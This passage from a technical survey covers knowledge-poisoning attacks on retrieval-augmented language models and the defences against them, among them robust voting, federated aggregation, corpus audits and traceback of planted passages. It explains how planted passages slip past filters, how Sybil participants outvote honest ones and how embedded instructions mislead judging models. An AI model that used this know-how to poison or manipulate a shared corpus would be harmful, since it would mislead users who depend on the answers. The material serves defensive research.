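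These attacks work because the filters rely on differences in form between planted passages and ordinary ones. Particular attack programs produce passages that repeat the question, resemble each other or read oddly, but attackers can avoid all of these traits. Planted passages do have to be relevant, but good passages are relevant too, so relevance doesn't distinguish them. Filters of this kind therefore can't detect a well-written passage that differs from an honest one only in being false.

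CamoDocs does not prove that an attack can hide every sign of poisoning at once. Its altered words have an average perplexity of about 400 under the small model GPT-2, so a perplexity filter might catch many of its passages. The seven defences it tested also did not include GuardRAG, TRIS, TriShieldRAG or RAGuard. Other attacks have produced poisoned passages fluent enough to get past perplexity filters, but those passages form clusters.

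### Training the retriever to avoid poison

A second RAGuard, unrelated to the first, tries to make the retriever itself rank planted passages lower. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, had a language model rewrite correct passages to include invented facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning. They then trained a retriever to minimise

$$L=\max\big(0,\;s(q,d^-)-s(q,d^+)+0.2\big)$$

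where s is the similarity between a question and a passage, d<sup>+</sup> is the correct passage and d<sup>−</sup> is its false rewrite. The loss reaches zero once the correct passage scores at least 0.2 higher. Some training examples used a random clean passage as d<sup>−</sup> instead, so that the retriever would still learn ordinary relevance.

When 10% of the Natural Questions examples contained poison, the attack still succeeded against the trained retriever on 7.2% of questions. The test was easy, though, since the keyword formula BM25 kept the attack's success rate at zero at poison rates of up to 20%, with no special training or filter.

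The poison in the tests came from the same three kinds of rewrite as the poison in training. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that the retriever would resist poison in an unfamiliar corpus, and they leave that test to future work. It may well not, because a true passage and its false rewrite can be almost identical in wording, and the retriever could tell them apart on a new question only if it had already learned the answer. They warn that it may instead partly memorise which passages are correct for the training questions. In joint training, the two hospitals with different pneumonia guidelines would also disagree about which version is correct.

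The system's second layer has the reader answer once with all the retrieved passages and once more with each passage left out. Passage i gets the score

$$A_i=(1-s_i)+0.5\,\max(0,\Delta H_i)$$

where s<sub>i</sub> is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔH<sub>i</sub> is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is absent. The system removes the passage with the highest score. This brought measured attack success to zero in every completed test on Natural Questions, at the cost of six runs of the reader for five passages.

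The method suits a single planted passage that changes the answer. It is weakest against the groups of passages that GuardRAG looks for. If five planted passages make the same claim, leaving one out barely changes the answer, so all five get low scores. A correct document that no other source supports could get a high score and be filtered out, because removing it also changes the answer.

### Why rare poison makes false alarms expensive

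Suppose a corpus has a million passages, 50 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of the poisoned ones while wrongly flagging only 1% of the good ones. It catches 47 or 48 bad passages and removes about 10,000 good ones. In general, the fraction of flagged passages that are really poisoned is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

where π is the fraction of the corpus that is poisoned, t is the fraction of poisoned passages that the filter catches and f is the fraction of good passages that it flags. In the example this comes to 0.47%, or about one in 210. For half of the flagged passages to be bad, the filter could wrongly flag only about one good passage in 21,000. Sending everything it flags to a human reviewer would avoid the deletions, but at five minutes each the reviews would take more than 800 hours.

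Filtering only the top-k passages removes far fewer good passages for each poisoned one than filtering the whole corpus, because retrieval has already concentrated the poison. If five of the ten passages retrieved for a question are planted, the same filter removes 4.75 of them on average and only 0.05 good ones. Most questions are not under attack, and for those the filter removes about one good passage in every ten questions. That usually leaves nine others to answer from, and the removed passage stays in the corpus for later questions.

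Real filters raise more false alarms than this one. On retrieved passages with no attack, Cheng and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 2% to 6% for their own filter and 21% to 47% for TrustRAG. GuardRAG removed 11% of clean passages per question on HotpotQA. It sets no minimum score for suspicion, so it removes a cluster whenever three or more passages are close enough to form one. Cheng and colleagues' rule about the two parts of a passage flags the most extreme 2.5% at each end, or about 50,000 passages in a corpus of a million. None of these filters is precise enough to delete documents from a whole corpus automatically.

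Filtering at answer time leaves planted passages in the store. In joint training, the filter would have to run on every retrieval in every round, and a planted passage that got through even once could affect the shared model. None of these experiments filtered passages during joint training.

### Who loses good documents

False alarms affect some participants more than others. Suppose seven hospitals base their pneumonia guidelines on the same national template and an eighth, hospital B, writes its own. None of the eight documents is poisoned. TRIS keeps the largest cluster, so it would probably drop B's guideline, even when B's own doctors ask the question. GuardRAG removes the tightest relevant cluster, so it might drop the other seven guidelines and keep B's.

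Experiments with both systems suggest such losses could be common. In the test with paraphrased questions, TRIS's clustering removed about 17 of the 50 passages retrieved on Natural Questions, but only two or three were planted. Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to an unattacked collection, similar to what might happen if several members summarised the same official guidance. GuardRAG then removed 36% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

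Filters that look for conflict can remove accurate new information. For example, if a language model learned in training that a pump is safe, the manufacturer's first recall notice will conflict with that. TRIS reduces this risk by keeping a passage when the model's confidence is low. In a small test with ten questions about events after the model's training, it kept all 50 honest passages, but the test did not cover outdated answers that the model gives with high confidence. TRIS also keeps passages with evidence of a legitimate update. This exception could let through ToxicRAG's planted passages, which present false claims as recent changes.

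Agreement among passages is good evidence only when the sources are independent, so counting how many agree does not solve the problem. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time and there are two possible answers. If three independent sources agree, the probability that they are right is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. If one participant wrote all three, the probability is still 80%. Having several models read the same passages does not help either. Mohanty and colleagues used three models, each from a different company. When all five passages were planted, the models' average agreement was 0.96 out of 1, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 99% of the questions.

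A coordinator could limit the harm by recording whose passages the filter removes and telling the owners. If a hospital that specialises in a rare disease loses far more passages than the others, a person should check the removed passages before anyone concludes the hospital is poisoning the corpus. The coordinator could also use the record to find cases where the filter has removed the only document on a subject. The system could then show the user that document with a warning instead of answering without it.

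## Combining evidence so that a few bad sources cannot decide the answer

Some planted passages will get past any filter. Robust aggregation reduces the damage by limiting how much any one passage, participant or training update can change the result. The simplest version is a vote. If six of nine honest passages lead the reader to the same answer, a tenth passage that supports a different answer can't change the outcome.

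The argument for voting has three premises:

- Bad inputs are few, and useful good inputs outnumber them.
- Good inputs mostly agree.
- The system judges each input apart from the others, so a bad input can change only its own vote.

If all three are true, the correct answer gets most of the votes from good inputs, and each bad input adds at most one vote to a wrong answer. In a shared corpus, any of the three can be false.

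Bad passages can tie or win a vote even when most passages are honest, because many honest passages don't answer the question. For most of the original Natural Questions items that Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested, only one of the top five passages was correct. A single planted passage would tie the vote at 1–1, since the other three would provide no answer.

Good sources disagree when practice differs or facts change, so a vote can reject hospital B's pneumonia guideline or the first recall notice for a pump. Voting can also fail on questions that need evidence from several documents, because each passage alone may not contain enough to answer them. The same limitation may hinder InceptionRAG, whose false answer also depends on the reader combining two passages.

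Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so the system doesn't judge each passage separately. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) planted one passage containing an instruction among ten web search results. Two small models then gave the attacker's answer to between 66% and 97% of short questions.

### Counting keywords over ten passages

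RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang and colleagues propose, restores the separation by having the reader answer once from each passage. For multiple-choice questions, it counts the answers. A planted passage may take any rank, but it pushes out only the lowest-ranked honest passage, so nine of the original ten remain. Suppose five of the nine support option A, three support B and one abstains. The planted passage can raise B to four votes at most, so A still wins. In general, the winner is safe if

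$$v_{\text{winner}}-v_{\text{runner-up}}>k'$$

where v counts the votes of the remaining honest passages and k′ is the number of planted ones. This is a certificate, a proof that the answer cannot change as long as no more than k′ passages are bad.

Open questions are harder because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords:

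1. The reader answers the question from each passage separately, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise its count.
3. It drops keywords whose count is below a threshold.
4. The reader answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage.

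Suppose the question is when a manufacturer recalled a pump. Six honest passages give 2019, three give no answer and a planted one gives 2021. In the tests on short questions, the threshold was a fifth of the number of answers, which is 1.4 for the seven answers here. The year 2019 is therefore kept and 2021 is dropped. With five answers or fewer, the threshold would be at most one, so a single planted passage would be enough to keep 2021 as well.

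The certificate for open questions covers everything the attacker could do to the keyword list. With a threshold of two and one planted passage, words in at least two honest answers always make the list, and words in none never do. The attacker can control only which words from exactly one honest answer are included. Three such words allow eight possible keyword lists. The certification program gives each list to the reader and certifies the question if every response contains the correct answer.

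RobustRAG also has a version that works one token at a time. The reader predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the system adds up the probabilities. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, which again limits its influence. The table covers both versions and two models with 7 billion parameters each:

| Questions | Correct with no attack | Certified correct with one planted passage in ten |
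|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, open | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, open | 53–62% | 26–36% |

A certified accuracy of 71% means that for 71 of the 100 test questions, no planted passage could have made the system answer wrongly, even if the attacker knew the whole system. Accuracy against real attacks was higher, at 51% to 72% on the open questions, and the attacker's answer appeared at most 15% of the time. With 100 questions per set, each certified figure could be off by about nine points in either direction.

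This kind of certificate can test a system but can't guarantee a live answer, because the certification program needs the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean. The results also depend on how much the passages repeat one another. Xiang and colleagues used Google results, which often contain several pages with the same fact. Certified accuracy would probably be much lower for a private corpus where one participant holds the only document on a subject. In the tests with Google results, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were bad.

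RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Its ten short prompts take less than ten times as long as the single ordinary prompt because that prompt contains all ten passages.

### Keeping the largest set of documents that agree

Reducing answers to keywords loses information, which matters most for long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead. The reader model first answers from each document separately, and the system discards documents that yield no answer. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Finally, the system gives the reader model the full text of the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other.

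When two sets are equally large, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. In one example, two of five documents are planted, and the largest sets of documents are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The system keeps {1, 2, 3}.

Shen and colleagues compared the method with RobustRAG's keyword version using GPT-4o-mini, ten documents and one planted instruction. These are the percentages of Natural Questions items answered correctly:

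| Method | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

The difference was larger for written biographies, which a language model scored out of 100. With no attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 and RobustRAG scored 61.2. Without a defence, the score fell from 81.0 to 9.8 when the planted document ranked tenth.

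If the contradiction checker never made mistakes, the method would find exactly the good documents whenever they were a majority. Shen and colleagues also prove a weaker result for an imperfect checker. If at most a fifth of the documents are bad and the checker's error rates are low enough, the chance of keeping a bad document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

However, the required error rate is hard to meet. With ten documents, two of them bad, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two good answers in fewer than one in 16 comparisons. With 50 documents, ten of them bad, the limit is one in 80. The proof is strongest for large sets of documents, but its condition is also hardest to meet there. The checker used in the experiments is right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These results don't establish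 that it meets the condition.

The exact search tries every possible set of documents: 1,024 sets for ten documents and about a million for 20. A computer can do this in milliseconds, so with ten documents, most of the computing time goes to generating the ten separate answers and making the 45 comparisons between them. For 50 documents, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two documents each, have the reader answer from each sample, and look for the largest set of samples whose answers agree. Each document has 90% of the weight of the one ranked just above it, so higher-ranked documents are more likely to be drawn.

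This version answered 68.6% of Natural Questions items correctly both with no attack and with a planted document ranked 50th. The sampling weights explain most of this resistance, because a document ranked 50th has only about a 2% chance of appearing in any of the samples. In another test, accuracy held up fairly well when the lowest-ranked 40% of documents were corrupted, but with the default weights those documents would account for less than 4% of the draws.

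Shen and colleagues designed ReliabilityRAG for web search, where search engines have spent decades making it hard for manipulated pages to rank highly. In a shared corpus with an ordinary retriever, rank measures only how well a passage matches the question. Attackers write their passages to match, so giving more weight to high ranks could help them. ReliabilityRAG also accepts other measures of reliability, so a consortium could use source scores instead, if those scores are hard to manipulate.

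### Combining passages inside the model

Both of these methods need a separate answer from each passage. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the passages' vectors before the reader answers. It retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 groups of three, and represents each group by joining its three vectors. It then chooses the group that lies closest to more than half of the others and gives the reader a weighted average of that group's three passage vectors.

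One planted passage appears in 21 of the 56 groups, so 35 groups are clean and form a majority. With two planted passages, only 20 groups are clean and the proof no longer applies. The main experiments used a poisoning rate of 20%, which is between one and two planted passages out of eight.

PRA-RAG's certificate also proves less than RobustRAG's. It limits how far planted passages can turn the combined vector, but it doesn't show that the answer stays the same. Under attack, the average limits ranged from about 48 to 134 degrees, depending on the model, the attack and the question set. Many of these limits rule out very little, because vectors 90 degrees apart already have a cosine similarity of zero.

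PRA-RAG performed much better in tests than the certificate would suggest. With the Vicuna model on MS-MARCO, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 33% to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 35% to 68%, but it also lowered accuracy with no attack from 73% to 63%. Across six models, four attacks and three question sets, no attack succeeded more than 9% of the time.

Tan and colleagues measured about 6 seconds per question for PRA-RAG and 26 to 27 seconds for RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues had measured less than two seconds for RobustRAG on short questions, so the gap depends heavily on hardware and software.

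*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) proposes a method, SDAG, that separates passages inside the reader. Normally, a reader processes later passages in the light of earlier ones, so a planted passage can alter how the reader represents a legitimate one. SDAG changes the attention mask, the setting that controls which parts of the input can affect which others, so that each passage can draw on the instructions but not on other passages. The question and the answer can still draw on everything.

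With one planted passage among five, SDAG lowered attack success on Natural Questions from 41% to 17% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose only from 33% to 37%, so most of the prevented attacks still produced a wrong answer. With three planted passages among ten, the attack succeeded 43% of the time with SDAG and 55% without it. Separation alone can't help much when many passages are bad, because SDAG doesn't count votes and provides no certified guarantee. Adding a filter that looks for similar passages lowered the attack success rate to 14%.

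SDAG needs only one run of the reader, but the operator must control the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. It also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, until Dekel and colleagues briefly retrained the model to work with the new mask. A consortium that trains its own reader could do this easily. CoRAG's Fusion-in-Decoder reader already separates documents in a similar way.

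### One participant with six passages

All of these defences limit the number of bad passages. Counting passages is the wrong approach in a shared corpus, because a participant can contribute as many as it likes. A manufacturer that supplies six of the ten retrieved passages has a majority, even though it is only one of many participants.

Lee and Kim (2026) tested this kind of majority in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Here, the attacker plants six passages written to look like independent sources for the same false answer, with varied wording (hence "polymorphic"). The model reading them also gets two passages that support the correct answer and two fillers.

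With 500 questions and a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, varying the wording had a large effect:

| Result | Six near-identical passages | Six varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The varied passages may have seemed more like independent confirmation, and they were harder to filter. A word-overlap check caught every group of near-identical passages but none of the varied ones. Comparing vectors caught 85.8% of the varied groups and flagged 1.8% of honest pairs on the same topic. A looser setting caught 98.6% but flagged 12.1% of the honest pairs.

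The attack success rate understates the harm in both columns, because most of the lost answers became refusals or unrelated mistakes. In the full test, with 2,982 questions and five models, at least 69% of the answers that were correct without the attack were lost. The strict exact-match scoring, under which the best model scored only 47% without an attack, doesn't explain the drop. The test used a deliberately severe ratio of six planted passages to two good ones. When the planted passages had to compete for places in the top ten, about four of the six got in.

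A per-participant cap changes the count. One version lets each participant fill only a fixed number of places in the top-k. Another gives each participant one vote, however many of its passages the retriever finds. Suppose the manufacturer's six passages all give a false answer, and four hospitals each supply one passage with the correct answer:

| Way of counting | Votes for the false answer | Votes for the correct answer |
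|---|---|---|
| One vote per passage | 6 | 4 |
| One vote per participant | 1 | 4 |
| One vote per participant, after the manufacturer registers six accounts | 6 | 4 |

A cap works best if the coordinator searches each participant's documents separately. Otherwise the manufacturer could fill all ten places and push the hospitals out before the vote begins. With separate searches, the reader can answer once from each participant's best passages. If at most f participants are bad, they can take f votes from the winner and give them to the runner-up. Their votes cannot have decided the outcome if

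$$v_{\text{winner}}-v_{\text{runner-up}}>2f$$

where v now counts all the participants' votes, including any bad ones. This rule follows from the arithmetic of voting and is not a tested system, but it has a practical advantage over RobustRAG's certificate. The coordinator can check it for a live question without knowing the correct answer or which participants are honest. With eight participants and one possibly bad, a result of 5–2 passes and 4–2 does not.

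The cap gives a specialist no more influence than anyone else. If one hospital holds the only documents on a rare disease, its answer may win 1–0 with seven abstentions, but the result can't pass the check. The system could show that answer with a note that it comes from a single source. The cap also doesn't detect when participants agree because they all copied one source, such as a national template.

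Lee and Kim modelled passages, not accounts, and didn't test a cap, but the last row of the table shows how an attacker could defeat one. A cap of one vote makes extra passages useless, so the attacker needs extra identities. Five false identities can outvote four honest participants who know the answer. A digital signature doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't show whether two keys belong to the same company.

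Some defences also assume that bad sources don't cooperate. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that compares documents from several owners and gives more credibility to claims that most of them support. Its security argument requires that fewer than half the owners be malicious and that the malicious ones act independently. A single party posing as many owners (a Sybil attack) would probably break both conditions.

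The best protection against Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as several, is organisational. A consortium can check company registers, count subsidiaries of the same company as one participant and require a contract before anyone gets a vote. Palanisamy and colleagues list both Sybil attacks and collusion among the threats to federated RAG. A consortium of a few verified hospitals could probably prevent false identities, but identity checks wouldn't stop real members from colluding.

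An attacker can use web pages to get around a cap even when every member is genuine. If the attacker published the same claim on five sites and five honest members each imported one of the pages, the claim would get five votes. Recording the original publisher would reveal some of these cases, but the attacker may have opened each site's account under a different name.

### Sixteen nodes, copper and wood

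In a federation, document owners may return only scores, so the coordinator can't inspect the evidence. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) addresses this case. Each owner, or node, scores every candidate answer from its own documents, and a lower score means a more plausible answer. Some nodes may be Byzantine, which means they can report anything.

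The coordinator returns a set of answers that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cutoff from calibration questions with known answers. If all nodes were honest, the coordinator would average their scores for the correct answer to each of n calibration questions and sort the averages. With a permitted error rate of α, the cutoff would be the value in position

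$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With nine calibration questions and α at 0.1, k is 9, so the cutoff is the largest of the nine averages. If the new question is of the same kind, the average score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the ten possible ranks, so it is at or below the cutoff at least 90% of the time.

Byzantine nodes can break this by reporting low scores during calibration, which lowers the cutoff, and high scores for the new question, which push the correct answer above it. To prevent this, Dubey and colleagues use the fact that the honest nodes are the same in both steps. The coordinator can't tell which nodes are honest, so it declares in advance how many may be bad and considers every group of nodes that could be the honest ones. For each group, it uses only that group's reports to calculate a cutoff and each candidate's average score. It keeps a candidate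 if, in at least one group, the candidate's average score is at or below the cutoff.

In their example, 16 nodes must decide which dry material conducts electricity: copper, wood, glass or rubber. At most two nodes are bad, which leaves 137 possible honest groups. On every calibration question, 14 nodes report 0 and the two bad ones report 0.8. For the new question, the 14 honest nodes report 0 for copper, 0.1 for wood, 0.2 for glass and 0.3 for rubber, while the bad ones report 0.9 for everything. The results for four of the possible groups are:

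| Group | Cutoff | Score for copper | Score for wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 honest nodes | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 13 honest, 1 bad | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.157 |
| 12 honest, 2 bad | 0.114 | 0.129 | 0.214 |
| All 16 nodes | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.200 |

Copper stays because the group of 14 honest nodes supports it. No group supports wood, because its score is always 0.1 above the cutoff. A cruder method would compare the lowest score for wood from one group (0.100) with the highest cutoff from another (0.114), and so keep wood. Plain averaging, which corresponds to the last row, would reject everything, including copper, and return an empty set.

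Dubey and colleagues prove that the set contains the correct answer with at least the chosen probability, whatever the bad nodes report, provided there are no more of them than declared. The probability is an average over questions, so it doesn't guarantee any particular answer. The set also includes every answer that the honest nodes would have kept by themselves. If nodes fail at random, the guarantee weakens according to the probability ε that more fail than declared:

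$$P(\text{correct answer in the set})\;\ge\;\frac{k}{n+1}\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

If each of the 16 nodes had an independent 5% chance of failing, ε would be about 4.3%, and a 90% guarantee would become about 86%.

This method depends less on agreement than a vote does. The guarantee holds even when honest nodes give very different scores, although their disagreement may add more wrong answers to the set. In simulations, allowing for six bad nodes instead of two added about 0.2 answers per question, compared with about one for the simplest version. Five of seven common ways to combine scores missed the 90% target when bad nodes switched from giving low scores to giving high ones, one by more than 30 percentage points.

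Dubey and colleagues tested a seemingly simpler approach, removing nodes that look unreliable. From a group of 16 Llama judges, they dropped the two that had made the most errors on other questions. This produced smaller sets of answers, but in two thirds of the runs it also removed answers that the honest judges supported.

The guarantee excludes several problems that matter in a shared corpus. It doesn't cover Sybil attacks, where one party could use six identities to exceed the declared number of bad nodes. It also doesn't cover poisoning of honest nodes' documents. If five owners import the same planted page, all five may report misleading scores in good faith. A node that follows an instruction hidden in a retrieved passage counts as bad, so one widely copied passage could create as many bad nodes as the guarantee allows.

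The method also requires a fixed list of candidate answers, and the nodes' documents and models can't change after calibration. A federation that adds documents every week would need to recalibrate to keep the guarantee. The extra computation is small for 16 nodes, at about 6 milliseconds for a batch of 667 questions after calibration, but with 64 nodes, up to three of them bad, there are 43,745 groups to check.

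### Trimmed means for training updates

Joint training combines model updates, and federated averaging gives one hostile participant a way to change the average as much as it likes. Two common alternatives treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value. A trimmed mean sorts the M participants' values, drops the b largest and b smallest, and averages the rest:

$$\text{trimmed mean}=\frac{1}{M-2b}\sum_{j=b+1}^{M-b}w_{(j)}$$

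where w<sub>(j)</sub> is the j-th smallest value. If at most b participants are bad and M is greater than 2b, the result always lies between the lowest and highest honest values.

Suppose seven honest participants want to change a parameter by 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.14, and a hostile one reports −5. The plain average is −0.519, which moves the parameter a long way in the wrong direction. The trimmed mean with b = 1, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is 0.118, and the median is 0.120.

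These rules make the same three assumptions as a vote. Participants compute their updates separately, but honest updates may not be similar. A hospital that trains on rare diseases may need changes that nobody else needs, and trimming would remove them. A hostile participant can also report values near the edge of the honest range and shift the model a little each round. Some federations encrypt updates so that the server can recover only their sum, which prevents it from sorting the individual values.

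Trimming probably does not protect against a poisoned training store. If a planted passage in CoRAG's shared store matches many of the training questions, many honest participants will retrieve it and calculate similar harmful updates. They report these updates accurately, so the server has no outlier to remove. This is an inference from how the aggregation rules work, because CRAB did not test robust aggregation.

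The robust rules could make the result worse than a plain average would. Suppose a planted passage affects five of eight honest participants, whose changes become 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34. The other three report 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. The plain average is 0.245, the trimmed mean is 0.253 and the median is 0.305. The unaffected participants are now the outliers, so the median is furthest from the 0.12 that training would have produced without the passage.

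If only one participant retrieves the passage, that participant's update may stand out, and trimming would reduce the damage. This is the more likely case for a passage aimed at a single question. Passages written to match a whole topic are a greater concern, especially when the participants all work in the same field.

A coordinator could try to make bad updates rare again by giving each participant a different part of the store during training. If each contributor's documents went to only one participant, a hostile contributor could directly affect only one update per round, and a trimmed mean would limit its influence. Participants couldn't use most of the shared documents while training, though they could still search the whole store when answering questions. Researchers would need to test whether joint training still helps enough with this restriction.

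## Auditing a corpus and tracing a wrong answer to its document

Filters and voting protect one answer at a time but leave the bad passages in the corpus, and a consortium has to find them before it can remove them. Reading a random sample is a good way to measure a corpus's general quality, but it almost never finds passages planted to change particular answers.

### What a random sample can find

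If a fraction p of the passages is poor, the probability that a random sample of n passages includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 2% of the passages in a corpus are poor, a sample of 300 has a 99.8% chance of including at least one of them. It would include six on average, and a count of six would put the true fraction between about 0.7% and 4.3%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a fairly clean corpus from one in which a tenth of the passages are junk. Reviewers should sample each participant's documents separately, because a participant that supplied 1% of the corpus would have only about three passages in a joint sample of 300.

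Suppose an attacker has planted 5 passages in a corpus of a million. Each has a 1% chance of being in a sample of 10,000, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 4.9%. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 450,000 passages, which would take more than 37,000 hours at five minutes each. Real attacks can be even sparser. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the poison in PoisonedRAG makes up less than 0.0002% of the corpus per question. With five planted passages among the 2.7 million in the Natural Questions collection, a sample of 10,000 would have only a 1.9% chance of including at least one.

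A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that nobody has poisoned the corpus. Finding no planted passages in a sample of 10,000 is still consistent with about 300 per million, enough to attack 60 questions with five passages each. The reviewers would also have to recognise a well-written false passage.

### Auditing by question

A planted passage has to rank in the top-k for the question it targets, so an auditor who asks that question will usually retrieve it. Reading the top ten passages for each of 1,000 questions takes no more work than reading 10,000 random passages, and it finds far more of the poison aimed at those questions. The auditor doesn't need the attacker's exact wording, since the PoisonedRAG attack usually still worked after Zou and colleagues reworded the questions.

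Choosing the questions is the hard part. If they cover 30% of the subjects an attacker might pick, the audit can find only about 30% of the attacks. A consortium could start with subjects where a false answer would do serious harm or earn somebody money, such as drug doses and product recalls. It should also include subjects where one participant supplies all the evidence. Participants can run their own private questions and report only the suspicious passages. Xu and colleagues also recommend auditing reliability over a range of questions, because an attacker may target a whole topic.

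To find out how much one participant affects the answers, the auditor can ask every question twice, with and without that participant's documents. The share of answers that change is

$$c_i=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}(q;\,D)\neq\text{answer}(q;\,D\setminus P_i)\big]$$

where Q is the set of audit questions, D is the whole corpus and P<sub>i</sub> is what participant i contributed. Scoring contributions by their effect on accuracy requires correct answers, but this comparison doesn't, so it can cover many more questions. With eight participants and 1,000 questions, it takes at most 9,000 runs of the reader. The auditor can skip a run whenever the participant has no passage in the top-k, because removing its documents then changes nothing.

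Suppose a manufacturer's documents change 40 of the 1,000 answers. In 37 of them, the documents add product details that nobody else supplied. In the other three, they turn a correct answer about a recall into a false one. A reviewer can find those three by reading 40 pairs of answers. A large c<sub>i</sub> is not evidence of wrongdoing, since a hospital with the only documents on a rare disease would also change many answers.

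The comparison can miss a false claim that two participants both supply. Removing each pair's documents in turn would catch it, but eight participants make 28 pairs to test. A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so the auditor should first ask each question twice with the full corpus to see how often the answers change on their own. The comparison also doesn't measure what a jointly trained model has learned from the documents.

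This participant-level audit is an untested proposal. The tracing methods below have been tested only on individual passages or smaller pieces of text.

### RAGForensics

Tracing usually starts when a user reports a wrong answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics, which takes the question and the reported answer and works as follows:

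1. It retrieves the five passages that best match the question.
2. A language model judges whether each passage tries to steer a reader towards the reported answer. The prompt tells the model to disregard whether the answer is true.
3. The system sets the flagged passages aside and searches again without them.
4. It stops when it has five passages that the model considers harmless.

RAGForensics handles poison spread over many documents by searching repeatedly. If an attacker planted 12 passages that outrank all the clean ones, the first two searches would each return five of them, the third would return the last two along with three clean passages, and the fourth would return only clean ones.

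In tests with three attacks and three question sets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the good ones. Performance stayed about the same when planted passages per question rose from 5 to 40. It needs a user's report and the text of the corpus, but not the correct answer or the internals of the retriever or reader.

The judging model doesn't check whether a passage is true, so a flag means only that the passage supports the reported answer. If a doctor at hospital A reports that "seven days" is the wrong length of treatment for pneumonia, RAGForensics would probably flag hospital B's legitimate guideline. The flag would explain the answer but would not justify deleting the guideline.

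RAGForensics also does badly when the attacker wants the model to refuse to answer. In tests reported in *Who Taught the Lie?*, it missed 61% to 80% of the passages planted by four refusal attacks on Natural Questions. After the researchers removed everything it had flagged, the attacks still succeeded 68% to 93% of the time. They attribute this to instructions in the planted passages, which misled the judging model as well as the model answering the question.

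### RAGOrigin

*Who Taught the Lie?*, a later paper by much of the same team, presents RAGOrigin. The system first determines how many of the top-ranked passages to examine. It divides the ranked passages into batches of five, gives each batch to the reader separately and checks whether the reader produces the wrong answer again. It stops once half of the batches tested so far have not produced that answer. With ten planted passages at the top of the ranking, the first two batches would produce it and the next two would not, so RAGOrigin would examine 20 passages.

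It then gives each passage u a responsibility score:

$$RS(u)=\frac{\overline{ES}(u)+\overline{SC}(u)+\overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

ES is the similarity between the passage's vector and the question's. SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage, and GC measures how well the same model can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question. The bars mean that RAGOrigin puts the three measures on a common scale before averaging them. A clustering program then splits the passages into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin flags the group with the higher average.

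Across nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1% of planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of good ones. Removing the flagged passages cut attack success to 1% or less, including for the refusal attacks. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight powerful GPUs. RAGOrigin needs access to the small model's token probabilities, but a 0.5-billion-parameter model was good enough, and the reader can be a closed commercial model.

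RAGOrigin also worked well when the poison was spread over several documents. With between 5 and 50 planted passages per question, it missed at most 3% of them. In another test, the attack worked only when the reader saw two planted passages together, as with InceptionRAG's split claims. RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of those passages and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the good ones. When several attackers promoted different false answers to the same question, it found the passages behind the reported answer. Passages behind the other false answers would stay in the corpus, so the coordinator would need to ask the question again after each removal.

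The clustering step's weakness is that it always produces two groups. When RAGOrigin was restricted to the top five passages, it missed up to 80% of the poisoned passages in some attacks, probably because all five were planted and it still labelled some of them good. It would also flag some passages if a user's report were mistaken and the corpus contained no poison.

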